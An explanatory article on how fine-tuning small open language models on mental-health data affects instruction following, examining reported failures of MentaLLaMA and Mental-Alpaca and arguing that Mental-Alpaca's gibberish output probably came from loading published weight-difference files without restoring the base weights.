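# Loss of Instruction Following in Small Open Language Models Fine-Tuned on Mental-Health Data

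## How a general model is adapted to mental-health work

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, it uses the text so far to compute a probability for every token that could come next, then picks one and adds it to the text. It computes these probabilities using its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A small open model has roughly 1 to 14 billion weights, and anyone may download them, run the model on their own machine and train it further. Mental-health researchers often train a general model of this kind on clinical text, labelled social-media posts or counselling dialogues, hoping to produce one that can spot signs of depression in a post or hold a supportive conversation.

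Further training can also damage abilities the model already had. One of these is instruction following, the ability to do the task a prompt sets and keep to its format, length and limits. *MindGuard* (Ji, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), which describes a mental-health first-aid assistant for phones, reported that two published mental-health models, MentaLLaMA and Mental-LLM, had lost some or nearly all of this ability.

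### From base model to chat model

The Allen Institute for AI published every stage of training for its Olmo 3 models, which makes them a convenient example. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe how the 7-billion-weight version first learned to predict up to 5.9 trillion tokens of general text, then 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen code, mathematics and question answering, then 50 billion more to prepare it for long documents. The result is a base model: one that predicts text and has had no separate training in answering requests. (The line is blurrier than the name suggests, since the Olmo team deliberately put some instruction data into the 100-billion-token stage.)

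A base model can contain a great deal of knowledge and still be awkward to use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, because lists of questions are common in text, while a chat model replies that the capital is Paris.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) makes most of that difference. Developers collect example prompts, pair each with the answer the model should give, and train on the pairs. For one pair, the quantity that training pushes down is the loss:

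L = −Σ log p(y_t | x, y_<t)

Here x is the prompt, y is the desired answer, y_t is the answer's token at position t, and y_<t is the sequence of answer tokens before it. p(y_t | x, y_<t) is the probability that the model, with its current weights, assigns to the correct next token given the prompt and the answer so far. Σ sums the logarithms of these probabilities over every token of the answer, and the minus sign makes the total positive. If the whole answer is the single token "Yes", the loss is about 0.69 when the model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.5, about 0.11 at 0.9, and 4.6 at 0.01. Each training step adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss.

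Fine-tuning uses the same loss as the base model's own training, except that the sum leaves out the prompt. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) splits the log-probability of a whole example into a part for the prompt and a part for the answer, and sets the prompt's part to zero. The prompt still influences each prediction, but only the answer tokens count towards the loss. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a model that also trains on the prompts may memorise them instead of learning to respond. Lambert writes that "The completions are what the model actually learns from", so when a completion is one word long, the model learns only from that word in that example.

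SFT is rarely the last step for a general chat model. The Olmo team followed it with training on pairs of better and worse answers, and then with reinforcement learning on tasks whose results can be checked. But a model learns the basic habit of answering early in SFT. Lambert suggests an exercise of training a 1-billion-parameter base model on example conversations. At first the model rambles, repeats the prompt and garbles the markers between speakers. After a few hundred updates, it gives concise answers and stops. Presumably, a few hundred updates on very different examples could change the habit again.

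Those markers make up the chat template. A model receives a single stream of tokens, so it needs markers to show where the standing instructions end, where the user's message begins and whose turn comes next. In the format Lambert describes, each message starts with an opening marker and a role (system, user or assistant) and ends with a closing marker. The prompt ends with the opening of an assistant turn, which cues the model to reply, and the model ends its reply by producing the closing marker. Model families use different markers. The rules for inserting them are usually in a configuration file next to the weights, and anyone who trains or runs the model needs to follow the same rules. A chat model that gets its prompt without the markers, or with another family's markers, has to continue text in a format it was not trained on.

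### A second round of training

Domain training applies the same supervised fine-tuning (SFT) procedure to narrower material, starting from either a base model or a chat model. Training adjusts the weights to make the new examples more probable. The SFT loss doesn't measure any other ability, so it still falls if a change to the weights improves predictions of depression labels but makes the model worse at following instructions such as "answer in three sentences".

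Full fine-tuning can change every weight, which gives the model the most freedom to fit the new data. It also takes a lot of memory, because the training software has to store several extra numbers for each weight. Developers limit how much the weights change mostly through the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves them. Lambert puts the usual SFT rate at 10 to 100 times lower than the rate for training the base model. For the earlier OLMo 2 models, the peak rate was 0.00001 for SFT and 0.0003 for the base model.

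LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. For example, if a weight matrix W has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers. LoRA replaces W with W + s·BA, where B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns, A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and s is a fixed scaling factor. The product BA is as large as W, but B and A together contain only about 131,000 trainable numbers, under 1% of the number in W. The rank here is 16, and a higher rank allows more complex changes to W. *Menta* (Zhang, Xue and colleagues, 2025) used rank 16 to turn Qwen3-4B, a chat model from Alibaba, into a classifier of Reddit posts. It added LoRA matrices to only two of the weight matrices in each attention layer, and so trained about 0.1% of the model.

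Continued pretraining resumes the base model's training in next-word prediction, using raw domain text. The text isn't divided into prompts and answers, so every token counts in the loss. Ji and colleagues used this method for MindGuard. They gathered about 100,000 professional articles, some 80 million tokens after cleaning, and mixed in 160 million tokens of general web text to guard against forgetting, a decline in abilities the model already had. Continued pretraining teaches vocabulary and facts but gives the model no practice in answering users, so the team followed it with SFT at a tenth of the learning rate used in that stage.

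### What the training data look like

Most research in this field is about detection. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *The Applications of Large Language Models in Mental Health*, reviewed 95 studies, of which 67 were on screening for or detecting disorders, 31 on supporting treatment, and 11 on counselling and education, with some studies in more than one category. Much of the available data therefore consists of labelled posts from Reddit or Twitter.

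In the simplest version, the label is one word or one digit. For example, a prompt might contain the post "Third night awake before the exam and my hands won't stop shaking" and the question of whether its writer is stressed, with "1" as the answer. Zhang and colleagues trained on four Reddit collections of this type, using prompts that allowed only a numeric label as the answer. One collection has 3,553 posts labelled for depression. Under the plain SFT loss, it provides about 3,553 answer tokens to learn from, excluding end-of-answer tokens, and all of them are digits.

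Other datasets add an explanation to the label. For the same invented post, the answer might be "Yes. Reasoning: The writer describes lost sleep and trembling before an exam, which are common signs of acute stress." Ji and colleagues drew on one such dataset, IMHI, and the sample they print also has a "Yes" followed by a paragraph of reasoning. Training on these answers still teaches the model to write full sentences, but always in the same order, with the label first and the reasoning second.

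Counselling dialogues are closer to what a chat model already does. In an invented example, a client writes that she has stopped answering her sister's calls, and the counsellor replies, "It sounds as if the calls have begun to feel like a demand. What goes through your mind when the phone rings?" These dialogues are scarcer, and developers often have to construct them. CPsyCoun, which the MindGuard team also used, consists of conversations reconstructed from written counselling reports. *Toward Zero-Egress Psychiatric AI* (2026) describes a set of about 2,000 conversations between psychiatrists and patients, each with a reasoning trace and a final diagnosis, so much of the training target is still a label and its justification.

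Continued pretraining uses raw articles, which are not written as questions and replies. For example, an article might include the sentence "In behavioural activation, patients schedule small rewarding activities and record their mood after each."

### Why the models are small

Nearly every paper raises privacy first. *Large Language Models in Mental Health Care* (Hua, Liu and colleagues, 2024) notes that a hospital or an app maker can run an open model on its own hardware, without sending patients' words to another company's servers. Sometimes this is close to a legal requirement. *MindGap* (2026), a proposal for a trauma-therapy assistant, cites US military and veterans' data rules that restrict sending patients' mental-health data to outside servers. Users seem to care about privacy too, although the evidence is thin. Of the 20 people who tried MindGuard for two weeks, 17 rated privacy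 above the better performance a remote model might offer, and 12 still worried about leaks even with the model running on their own phone.

Memory also determines the cost and whether a phone can run the model. At the usual 16 bits per weight, each billion weights takes 2 gigabytes. PrismML's *Announcing Bonsai 27B* (2026) gives 54 gigabytes for a 27-billion-weight model and 18 for a version compressed to about 4 bits per weight, which is still too much for a phone. The 4-billion-weight Menta, compressed to 4 bits per weight, ran in about 3 gigabytes on an iPhone 15 Pro Max. Phones are becoming able to run larger models, since PrismML has compressed its 27-billion-weight model to 3.9 gigabytes, which fits on an iPhone 17 Pro.

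Small models can be less accurate on some tasks. Menta matched or slightly beat two larger fine-tuned models at detecting stress and the presence of depression. But when judging whether a user showed any sign of suicide risk, it was right 51% of the time, against 73% and 87% for the larger two. About 78% of the users in that dataset showed such signs, so flagging everyone would have been more accurate than using Menta.

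Developers in 2026 have plenty of small open models to start from. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Google's latest on-device AI model is custom-made for your laptop* that Google released the phone-sized Gemma 4 E2B and E4B in April and a 12-billion-weight version for laptops in June. Mistral's Ministral 3 family comes in 3, 8 and 14 billion weights, and each size has both a base and an instruction-tuned version, according to *Recipe for Smaller, Capable Models*. *Represented but misread* (2026), a November study of how training after the base stage changes models, used Qwen3 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B, among others. Artificial Analysis' *Comparisons of Small Open Source AI Models (4B-40B)* also lists K2 Horizon 7B. Mental-health work tends to use older models. The psychiatric system with the 2,000 conversations, published in April 2026, runs on versions of Gemma, Phi-3.5-mini and Qwen2,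 and the last two date from 2024.

### Five ways of not following an instruction

"The model ignores instructions" can describe very different outputs. Suppose a user gives a fine-tuned model a week of sleep diary entries and asks for a three-sentence summary that doesn't name a diagnosis.

| Failure | What comes back |
|---|---|
| Ignoring one constraint | Three accurate sentences, the last of which names insomnia disorder |
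| Answering in the training format | "Yes. Reasoning: The post expresses…", or just "1" |
| Echoing the prompt | The request to summarise the diary, copied out again |
| Endless repetition | "The user slept badly. The user slept badly." and so on up to the length limit |
| Output that is not language | Word fragments, bits of code and symbols in no order |

Ignoring one constraint is the mildest failure and the hardest to attribute to fine-tuning, because small models also do it without fine-tuning. Zhang and colleagues found that, before any mental-health training, models with about 1 billion parameters often failed to give the required one-digit answer. A missed constraint therefore counts as a loss of instruction following only if the original model met it on the same prompt.

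When a model answers every prompt fluently but in the format of its fine-tuning data, the data are the obvious likely cause. The cause of echoing is harder to identify because base models ordinarily echo too. When Ji and colleagues asked InternLM2-base-7B, which had no instruction training to lose, for a mental-health report, it repeated their instructions back. Endless repetition often means that the model never produces the token that ends its response, which can happen because the training examples lacked one or because the prompt used the wrong template.

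A base model has not been trained to follow instructions, but it still writes grammatical sentences. A model that produces fragments and symbols has therefore lost something more basic than the ability to follow instructions, or the software is running it with the wrong weights.

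## Two mental-health models reported to have stopped following instructions

Developers trained Mental-LLM and MentaLLaMA to detect signs of mental illness in social-media posts, and both models largely succeeded on their developers' own tests. Mental-LLM's training answers were labels alone, while MentaLLaMA's were labels followed by explanations. Ji and colleagues then gave both models a task far from anything in that training, and both failed it in very different ways.

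### Mental-Alpaca: six labelling tasks

Xu, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Mental-LLM*, compared several ways of getting language models to recognise stress, depression and suicide risk in online posts. The Mental-LLM project produced two models, Mental-Alpaca (7 billion weights) and Mental-FLAN-T5 (11 billion). Mental-Alpaca started from Alpaca, which *PsyEval* (2023), a benchmark of mental-health tasks, describes as a 7-billion-weight LLaMA model from Meta with further training on 52,000 instruction-following examples. Alpaca could therefore answer ordinary requests before it was trained on any mental-health data.

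The new data came from four Reddit collections with human labels. The first labels posts as stressed or not. The second grades the same posts for depression, which gave the team a yes-or-no task and a four-level task. The third marks suicidal thoughts. For the fourth, four psychiatrists rated the suicide risk of 500 users on five levels, and the team used these ratings for a yes-or-no task and a graded task. The six tasks have 2,838, 2,842, 2,842, 1,516, 400 and 400 training examples, or 10,838 in all, but only about 5,000 distinct texts because several tasks share posts.

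Each prompt contained the post, a question about it and a limit on the output, such as "Only return yes or no". The answer was the label. Xu and colleagues trained for three epochs (passes through the data) at a learning rate of 0.00002. They describe updating the model's parameters and mention LoRA only for a different model, Alpaca-LoRA, so they presumably used full fine-tuning.

They measured detection by balanced accuracy. On a yes-or-no task, this is the average of the share of positive cases and the share of negative cases that the model labels correctly. A model that gives every post the same answer scores 0.5 with two possible answers, 0.25 with four and 0.2 with five, however unevenly the posts are split among them.

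| Task | Alpaca | Mental-Alpaca | GPT-4 (2023), best prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stress, yes or no | 0.593 | 0.816 | 0.725 |
| Depression, yes or no | 0.522 | 0.775 | 0.724 |
| Depression, four levels | 0.431 | 0.746 | 0.656 |
| Suicidal thoughts, yes or no | 0.493 | 0.724 | 0.647 |
| Suicide risk, yes or no | 0.518 | 0.730 | 0.760 |
| Suicide risk, five levels | 0.232 | 0.403 | 0.441 |

The average gain over Alpaca is 23.4 percentage points. Alpaca had scored close to chance on several of these tasks, but after a fairly small amount of training it beat a far larger model on four of the six. Balanced accuracy also rose on three datasets that the team had kept out of training, from 0.527 to 0.604 on another set of Reddit posts, from 0.569 to 0.718 on tweets, and from 0.557 to 0.819 on short messages about everyday stress.

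Xu and colleagues also tuned Alpaca on one collection at a time, with worse results. The version tuned only on the suicide-risk data scored exactly 0.500 on both stress and yes-or-no depression, while plain Alpaca scored 0.593 and 0.522. A model would score exactly 0.500 if it gave the same answer for every post. The paper doesn't break the score down, so we can only infer that this happened. If it did, narrow data from a few hundred users was enough to stop the model from responding to a slightly different question.

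In a short case study near the end of the paper, Xu and colleagues changed the prompt's output constraint to ask for a label and then step-by-step reasons. Untuned Alpaca could do this, though imperfectly. Given a post from someone trapped in a bad rental contract, it answered "yes" and listed five numbered reasons, including an invented worry about a friend's safety. Untuned FLAN-T5 gave a couple of basic sentences. After tuning, both models were "no longer able to generate reasoning sentences", even when the prompt explicitly asked for them.

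This is a loss of instruction following by the definition used here, and the people who trained the models reported it themselves. The prompt asked for two things, and the original model supplied both, but the tuned model supplied only one. It also happened to two models from different families that had only the mental-health data in common, so that data is the most likely cause. Xu and colleagues also attribute the problem to the data, because they had tuned "solely on classification tasks", and they suggest adding examples that contain reasoning. They call the problem a major limitation in their advice to other developers but leave it out of their section on limitations, where they write only that they haven't evaluated reasoning systematically. They don't report how many prompts they tried.

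### MentaLLaMA: labels with explanations

In *MentalLaMA*, Yang, Xie and colleagues (2023) criticized detection models for giving labels without reasons. They combined ten existing datasets covering eight tasks, including detecting depression, loneliness and the causes of stress, and added an explanation to every label. Experts wrote 350 explanations, and ChatGPT wrote the rest from prompts that contained the correct label and two of the experts' examples for each class. The resulting dataset, IMHI, has 72,095 training examples.

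The answers all put the label before the reasoning, and the requests are just as uniform. Each of the ten datasets uses a single question template, such as "Does the poster suffer from stress?", which comes after the post. One dataset supplies 34,822 of the training examples, so nearly half of all the examples contain the same question about which disorder's symptoms a post shows. MentaLLaMA's training therefore involved much more sentence writing than Mental-Alpaca's, but hardly more kinds of request.

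The team trained three models: MentaLLaMA-7B from the Llama 2 base model, and MentaLLaMA-chat-7B and MentaLLaMA-chat-13B from Meta's chat versions. Training ran for up to ten epochs at a learning rate of 0.00001, and the team kept the version that did best on separate validation examples. Each update used 256 examples, so one epoch would take about 280 updates and ten would take about 2,800.

The measure of correctness is weighted F1, which combines the share of a model's positive calls that are right with the share of true cases it finds, then averages the result over the classes, weighted by size. On a 0-to-100 scale, MentaLLaMA-chat-13B scored 75.8 on stress and 85.7 on one of the depression sets, compared with 36.3 and 54.1 for Llama 2 13B without the training. Three psychology doctoral students also rated 200 of the model's explanations, and the average ratings were above 2.2 out of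 3 for consistency, reliability, professional soundness and overall quality.

Yang and colleagues describe their models as having "instruction-following capability", but their tests were narrower than that phrase suggests. In one experiment they left four tasks out of training and then tested the model on them, and the 13-billion-weight version beat ChatGPT on three of the four. This is evidence of generalisation, but all four tasks still consist of a post and one question about it.

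Their scoring also couldn't have detected a format failure. Some of the models they compared didn't answer in the standard pattern, so the team used separate classifiers to extract a label from each model's reply. A reply that rambled or ignored the requested layout could still count as correct if the classifier found the right label in it.

One result in the paper suggests that at least some of the earlier chat training survived. Yang and colleagues trained the base and chat versions of Llama 2 7B on identical data, and the chat version wrote better explanations on all ten test sets, according to an automatic score. If the new training had erased everything Meta's chat training added, the two versions should have scored about the same. The result doesn't show whether the model could still write, for example, a shopping list or a report with five headings.

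### The MindGuard test

Ji and colleagues' assistant has to read a week of data about a user and write a structured assessment. In September 2024, they published how several other models performed on the same task.

The prompt assigns the model the role of a mental-health first-aid assistant. It supplies readings from a fitness tracker (calories, distance, active minutes, sleep scores, heart rate), a record of exercise and meals, and the user's own reports of fatigue, mood, readiness for exercise, soreness and stress. It then asks for five sections:

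1. a summary of the user's mental state
2. the main findings from the sensor data
3. how the two sources relate
4. whether the user should seek professional support, with a YES or NO tag
5. possible areas of concern

A model can fail this in many small ways, which makes it a reasonable test of instruction following.

Llama 2 13B Chat wrote all five sections under the right headings and tagged its recommendation YES, but it also copied the instruction about the tag into the report. The 7-billion-weight chat version also wrote five sections and advised the user to seek help immediately, but left out the tag. It said the user's "low" distance suggested a sedentary lifestyle, although both users whose data Ji and colleagues print covered more than 8 kilometres a day on average. The report is unsuitable for a clinic, but apart from the missing tag, it has the structure the prompt requested.

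MentaLLaMA returned three short lines that begin with the word "Hint" and list tags the writer of the analysis may use. The wording for the first pair, YES and NO, comes almost unchanged from the prompt. The output then adds HIGH and LOW for the severity of a problem, and INCREASE and DECREASE for changes since earlier weeks, but neither pair is in the prompt. It contains no summary, findings or recommendation. The text is grammatical and on topic, and it reads like a further paragraph of the instructions.

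The output that Ji and colleagues attribute to Mental-LLM is a block of word pieces, names, programming terms and stray symbols. "Brigade", "mayo" and "valor" appear beside "ExceptionClasses" and "paramsReset", and a few pieces, such as "brig" and "liberty", recur. The output contains no label and no complete sentence.

When the InternLM2 base model echoed the prompt, it printed some chat-template markers, copied the opening sentences and broke off. MentaLLaMA's fragment is closer to this output than to what the Llama 2 reports describe. Both models continued the prompt instead of answering it, but MentaLLaMA made up new material.

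Ji and colleagues judged from the outputs that MentaLLaMA's ability to follow instructions is "somewhat diminished" and that Mental-LLM shows a "near-total loss" of it. To support this, they compared the mental-health models with their base models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers many school and professional subjects. They report that MindGuard held up well, MentaLLaMA kept "an acceptable level of performance", and Mental-LLM lost general abilities that its base model had.

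They attribute the loss of instruction following in both models to overfitting, where a model fits its training examples so closely that it does badly on other inputs. They say Mental-LLM overfitted the input-output pairs in its training data.

### One output per model

The evidence is weak because Ji and colleagues show only one report from each model and give no failure rate. They write that the two models "entirely fail" on their tasks, which suggests that they saw more outputs than they printed, but they don't give the number of attempts. If the printed outputs were all the evidence, each model would have failed once in one attempt, and the 95% confidence interval for its true failure rate would run from 2.5% to 100%.

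That range matters because untuned models, including large ones, also miss instructions. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Large Language Models on Mental Illnesses* (2024) found that Mistral Medium and Claude 3 Opus, both large general models, often didn't keep to the requested output on mental-health prompts. Repeating the request for a concise answer generally helped. In the same evaluation, Mistral 7B failed to follow the instructions in 12.29% of its responses, while the rate for some later Mistral models was close to zero. In the MindGuard test, one of the two untuned chat models also left out the tag.

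An ordinary chat model sometimes drops a constraint and might occasionally produce a fragment with a missing tag, like MentaLLaMA's, but it almost never produces a page of word fragments like the one Ji and colleagues got from Mental-LLM. A single sample is therefore weak evidence about how often MentaLLaMA fails, but fairly strong evidence that something was badly wrong with the copy of Mental-LLM that they ran, though it can't identify the problem.

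Neither team trained its model to interpret heart rates or write reports, so failing at this task doesn't mean that either model is bad at its intended job. MentaLLaMA's failure still counts as a loss, because Llama 2 Chat had no special training for the task either and it produced the report. But the test doesn't show whether MentaLLaMA could still follow a milder request, such as summarising a post in three sentences, which is much closer to what it was trained to do.

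For MentaLLaMA, the comparison at least involves the right pair of models. Yang and colleagues did build a version from Llama 2 13B Chat, which is the model that Ji and colleagues place beside it. For Mental-LLM, the pairing is wrong. Ji and colleagues present Llama 2 7B Chat as its original model, but Mental-Alpaca came from Alpaca, and Alpaca came from the first LLaMA. Llama 2 Chat had also been through reinforcement learning from human feedback, a further stage of training that uses people's preferences between answers. Alpaca had only its 52,000 examples. Perhaps Alpaca could have written the five-part report, but the test doesn't show it, and without that result there is no before to compare with the after. (Ji and colleagues also don't specify which of the two Mental-LLM models they ran. The comparison with a 7-billion-weight Llama suggests Mental-Alpaca.)

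Ji and colleagues also write that MentaLLaMA achieved only acceptable MMLU results "despite integrating LoRA", but Yang and colleagues describe no use of LoRA for any of their three models, including the 13-billion-weight chat version. Unless Ji and colleagues tested some other release, their result is not evidence about whether LoRA protects general abilities.

### Does overfitting explain it?

Overfitting, in the textbook sense, shows up as poor results on new examples of the same task. Mental-Alpaca scored well on posts that the team had held back from training (see the table above), and it also improved on tweets and text messages. MentaLLaMA's training included a validation step meant to catch this kind of overfitting. If Ji and colleagues mean that the models memorised their training posts, the developers' own results are evidence against that.

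Ji and colleagues may mean, more loosely, that the models became so used to one kind of answer that they gave it everywhere. This fits the case study by Xu and colleagues very well, since a model trained only on labels kept giving labels when the prompt asked for reasons, but it fits the MindGuard outputs badly. A model stuck in Mental-Alpaca's training format should answer a request for a report with "yes" or "no", and one stuck in MentaLLaMA's should write "Yes. Reasoning:" and a paragraph about the user, but neither model did this. MentaLLaMA's output continues the prompt, which could result from a weakened habit of answering or from a missing or wrong chat template. Ji and colleagues give the wording of their prompt but not the template they used for each model.

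The amount of training doesn't match the damage either. Mental-Alpaca went through 10,838 examples three times, for about 32,500 presentations. MentaLLaMA may have had as many as 720,000, about 22 times as many, though at half the learning rate, and an earlier version may have been kept. If repetition alone did the harm, MentaLLaMA should be the worse of the two. Training on full explanations may have kept MentaLLaMA in the habit of writing sentences, while one-word answers gave Mental-Alpaca no such practice. This could plausibly explain why only MentaLLaMA can still explain itself, but it doesn't explain well why a model would lose the ability to produce words. Ji and colleagues report no experiment that could settle this, such as testing a version from earlier in training.

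The MMLU result adds less support than it seems to. MMLU mostly measures knowledge, and a model can answer a chemistry question correctly but fail to keep to a word limit. The team also presumably used the same copy of Mental-LLM for MMLU and the report, so the benchmark would not independently confirm the damage. If a loading error had corrupted that copy, it would have failed both tests.

The scrambled text is also hard to reconcile with the results that Xu and colleagues published. In their tests, Mental-Alpaca separated stressed posts from calm ones with a balanced accuracy of 0.816, which it could not have done if it responded to everything with scrambled text. Either the model fails completely on prompts unlike its training data and works normally on the rest, or Ji and colleagues ran a different model from the one Xu and colleagues tested.

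## Whether the unintelligible output came from training or from loading the model wrongly

Ji and colleagues may have run something other than the model Xu and colleagues tested. The files published as Mental-Alpaca appear to contain only weight differences, each weight's tuned value minus its original value, which are unusable until someone adds the original weights back. A network running on the differences alone would produce roughly the kind of text that Ji and colleagues printed. This is an inference from the public files and the printed output, and it still needs a direct test.

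### The published files

Developers usually share open models on Hugging Face, a website that keeps each model in a repository with a dated history of uploads, each given a short title by the uploader. The weights for Northeastern University Human-centered AI Lab's *mental-alpaca* (2023) were uploaded on 21 August 2023 under the title "Weight diff between original llama 7b and mental llm". The repository's file list shows the same title next to every weight and tokenizer file.

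The title could be a mistake, but the sister model makes that less likely. The same account uploaded Mental-FLAN-T5 on the same day, and the title in NEU-HAI's *mental-flan-t5-xxl* (2023) is "add ckpt from 3 epoch finetune", where "ckpt" means checkpoint, a complete saved model. Licensing also gave the lab a reason to treat the two models differently. Meta gave the first LLaMA only to researchers who applied for it and didn't let them pass the weights on, so groups that fine-tuned it often released only the differences between their weights and Meta's. FLAN-T5 was free to redistribute.

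If Mental-Alpaca's files contained a weight difference rather than a complete model, nothing about them would alert a user. A difference contains one number per weight, so it takes up as much space as the model. Mental-Alpaca's three weight files total about 27 gigabytes, and their listed sizes match those of a complete model from the same lab, *Llama-2-7b-alpaca-cleaned*. Standard loading software would accept either set of files without an error. Mental-Alpaca's repository lacks the training records found in the complete model's, but people often leave those out.

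The NEU Human-centered AI Lab's *Model Card for mental-alpaca* has no step for adding weights back, and its sample code loads a different repository, Llama-2-7b-alpaca-cleaned. According to the lab's *Model Card for Llama-2-7b-alpaca-cleaned*, that model is Llama 2 7B tuned on general instruction data, with no mental-health training. Anyone who copied the sample code would therefore get a working general assistant presented as Mental-Alpaca. Ji and colleagues don't describe how they loaded the model, but they got fragments, so they presumably put the name of the Mental-Alpaca repository into the code and loaded its files directly.

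*ProMind-LLM* (2025), a later paper on mental-health assessment from sensor data, prints a longer version of the same output and labels it Mental-Alpaca. This label confirms which of the two Mental-LLM models produced the output. The openings of the two versions match piece by piece, so the longer version doesn't count as a second test of the model.

Other users could make the same mistake. *NEU-HAI/mental-alpaca* (2023), a page by Featherless, a company that runs open models for customers, lists the repository as an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model ready for text generation.

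### Adding the original weights back

Suppose one weight in LLaMA 7B is 0.0210 and training moves it to 0.0213. The difference file holds 0.0003 at that position. The user adds 0.0003 to 0.0210 to recover the tuned weight, and repeats this for each of the roughly 6.7 billion weights to recover the tuned model.

Stanford's Alpaca, from which Mental-Alpaca came, also has a public release as a difference from Meta's LLaMA weights. tatsu-lab's *Stanford Alpaca-7B* describes how to recover the full model. The user converts the LLaMA weights to Hugging Face's format, downloads the difference, and runs weight_diff.py with the locations of both and an output folder. Only the files in the output folder are a usable model.

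The weights added back must be the same ones the developers subtracted. For Mental-Alpaca, the upload title suggests these are the weights of Meta's first LLaMA 7B. Adding Alpaca's weights instead would count Alpaca's tuning twice. The model card is confusing because it names Stanford Alpaca as the starting point but refers users to the terms for Llama 2 7B.

Adding the differences to the wrong original probably wouldn't produce gibberish, provided the differences are small. If Llama 2 7B Chat has −0.0140 at the position in the example, adding 0.0003 gives −0.0137, which is almost the same weight. Across the whole network, the result would be a slightly altered Llama 2 7B Chat. Ji and colleagues took that model for the original. If they had added its weights to the files, they would probably have got a readable report, so the fragments suggest that they didn't add any weights.

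### Why differences alone give word fragments

A Llama-type model turns each token into a list of 4,096 numbers, a vector, and passes it through 32 layers. Each layer computes an adjustment and adds it to the vector. Before each computation, the network normalises the vector to keep its numbers at a steady size:

output_i = g_i · x_i / √(mean(x²) + ε)

Here x_i is one of the 4,096 numbers, mean(x²) is the average of their squares, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The division brings the numbers to a typical size of about 1. The model then multiplies each one by g_i, a scale it learns for that position. Every g_i starts at 1 in training, and many stay fairly close to 1.

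In a difference file, g_i is only the amount by which fine-tuning changed the scale, perhaps 0.0003, so the normalised vector shrinks by a factor of thousands. It is then multiplied by weight matrices that also contain only tiny changes, which makes every layer's adjustment close to zero. Information moves from one token to another only through those adjustments, so the final vector carries almost nothing from the rest of the prompt and only a trace of the most recent token.

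Finally, the network normalises the vector again and computes a score for each of the 32,000 tokens in its vocabulary. Each score is the sum of 4,096 products, each of a number in the vector and a weight in the output matrix. If both are about 0.0003, each product is about 0.00000009. Even if all 4,096 products had the same sign, they would add up to only about 0.00037.

The model converts scores to probabilities with the softmax function, p_k = exp(s_k) / Σ exp(s_j), where s_k is the score of token k and the sum covers the whole vocabulary. In a working model, a token that leads another by 10 points is about 22,000 times as probable. When all the scores lie within 0.00037 of zero, every token has a probability of about 1 in 32,000, and the likeliest beats the least likely by less than a tenth of one percent. The software still has to pick something, so it picks "mayo" or "paramsReset". (Real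 differences vary in size from weight to weight, so these figures only illustrate the scale of the effect.)

However, the printed text is less random than this. The longer version in *ProMind-LLM* has roughly 220 pieces. If each were drawn uniformly from 32,000 tokens, fewer than one pair of pieces would match on average. But "liberty" occurs seven times, and "brig" and "Kind" six times each. Some sequences also recur, with "yeah" followed by "Chal" twice and "Kind" followed by "Connection" twice.

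Nearly flat scores could still produce this repetition. Generation software commonly draws only from the highest-scoring tokens, such as the top 50, and a token can get into that group with a very slightly higher score. The scores would also depend mostly on the current token, so the same tokens would tend to follow it each time. But a network badly damaged by training might repeat itself too, so the repetition is only weak evidence for the loading explanation.

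### What would settle it

The quickest test is to read the g values of the final normalisation in the Mental-Alpaca files, which doesn't require running the model. If they are around 1, the files hold complete weights and the loading explanation is wrong. If nearly all are close to zero, the files hold differences.

In the latter case, the next step is to add LLaMA 7B's weights and test the recovered model on held-out posts from the stress dataset, using the prompts from Xu and colleagues. Its balanced accuracy should be close to the published 0.816. Readable text alone doesn't prove that the recovery worked, because adding the wrong original model's weights could also produce it.

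The MindGuard prompt can then be given to both the recovered Mental-Alpaca and Alpaca, the model before mental-health training. If Alpaca writes a report and Mental-Alpaca answers "yes", training did weaken its instruction following, but the fragments came from loading the model wrongly. If both write reports, Mental-Alpaca has not lost instruction following on this task. If Mental-Alpaca still produces fragments, Ji and colleagues were right about how badly it fails.

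Benchmark scores offer a partial check. In March 2024, an automated account proposed adding results from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public comparison of open models, to the Mental-Alpaca repository. If the leaderboard ran the bare differences, the scores should be what guessing would give. Hugging Face's archived results show how broken, damaged and healthy models differ:

| Model | MMLU | HellaSwag | Winogrande | GSM8K |
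|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25 | 25 | 50 | about 0 |
| ultra_llm_merged | 24.6 | 26.4 | 49.6 | 0 |
| lloma_step400 | 30.6 | 59.5 | 65.3 | 1.8 |
| lloma_step200 | 43.6 | 77.1 | 70.9 | 4.2 |
| kuchiki-l2-7b | 47.7 | 78.4 | 73.1 | 4.5 |

The first three benchmarks are multiple choice, and GSM8K has school mathematics problems that need a worked answer. The merged model scores at chance on every benchmark. The two lloma models had continued pretraining and, judging by their names, appear to be snapshots from one run. The later one is clearly worse, but it still scores far above chance on HellaSwag, which tests completing everyday descriptions.

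Mental-Alpaca scores in that middle range would be evidence of real damage from training. Scores at chance would suggest a broken copy but wouldn't identify the fault. Normal scores would be harder to interpret, because the leaderboard records a weight type for each entry and so may have been able to add weight differences back to the base model before testing.

### Other faults that imitate forgetting

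Several other mistakes can make a healthy model look as if training had harmed it. Some of them produce unreadable text.

Loading the model with the wrong tokenizer, which converts text to token numbers and back, could make fluent output unintelligible. If token 3,000 is "the" in the model's own table and "brig" in the one the software uses, every "the" the model generates appears as "brig". Common words would then appear as repeated nonsense, which would also explain the repeats in the Mental-Alpaca sample. A wrong tokenizer is a less likely explanation for that sample, however, because the repository includes a tokenizer and Meta used the same one for LLaMA and Llama 2.

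Loading a model in float16 can cause numerical overflow, because this 16-bit format can't hold a number above 65,504. A model trained in a format with a wider range may exceed that limit partway through its layers. The result becomes infinite, later steps turn it into an invalid value, and the software crashes or prints one symbol over and over.

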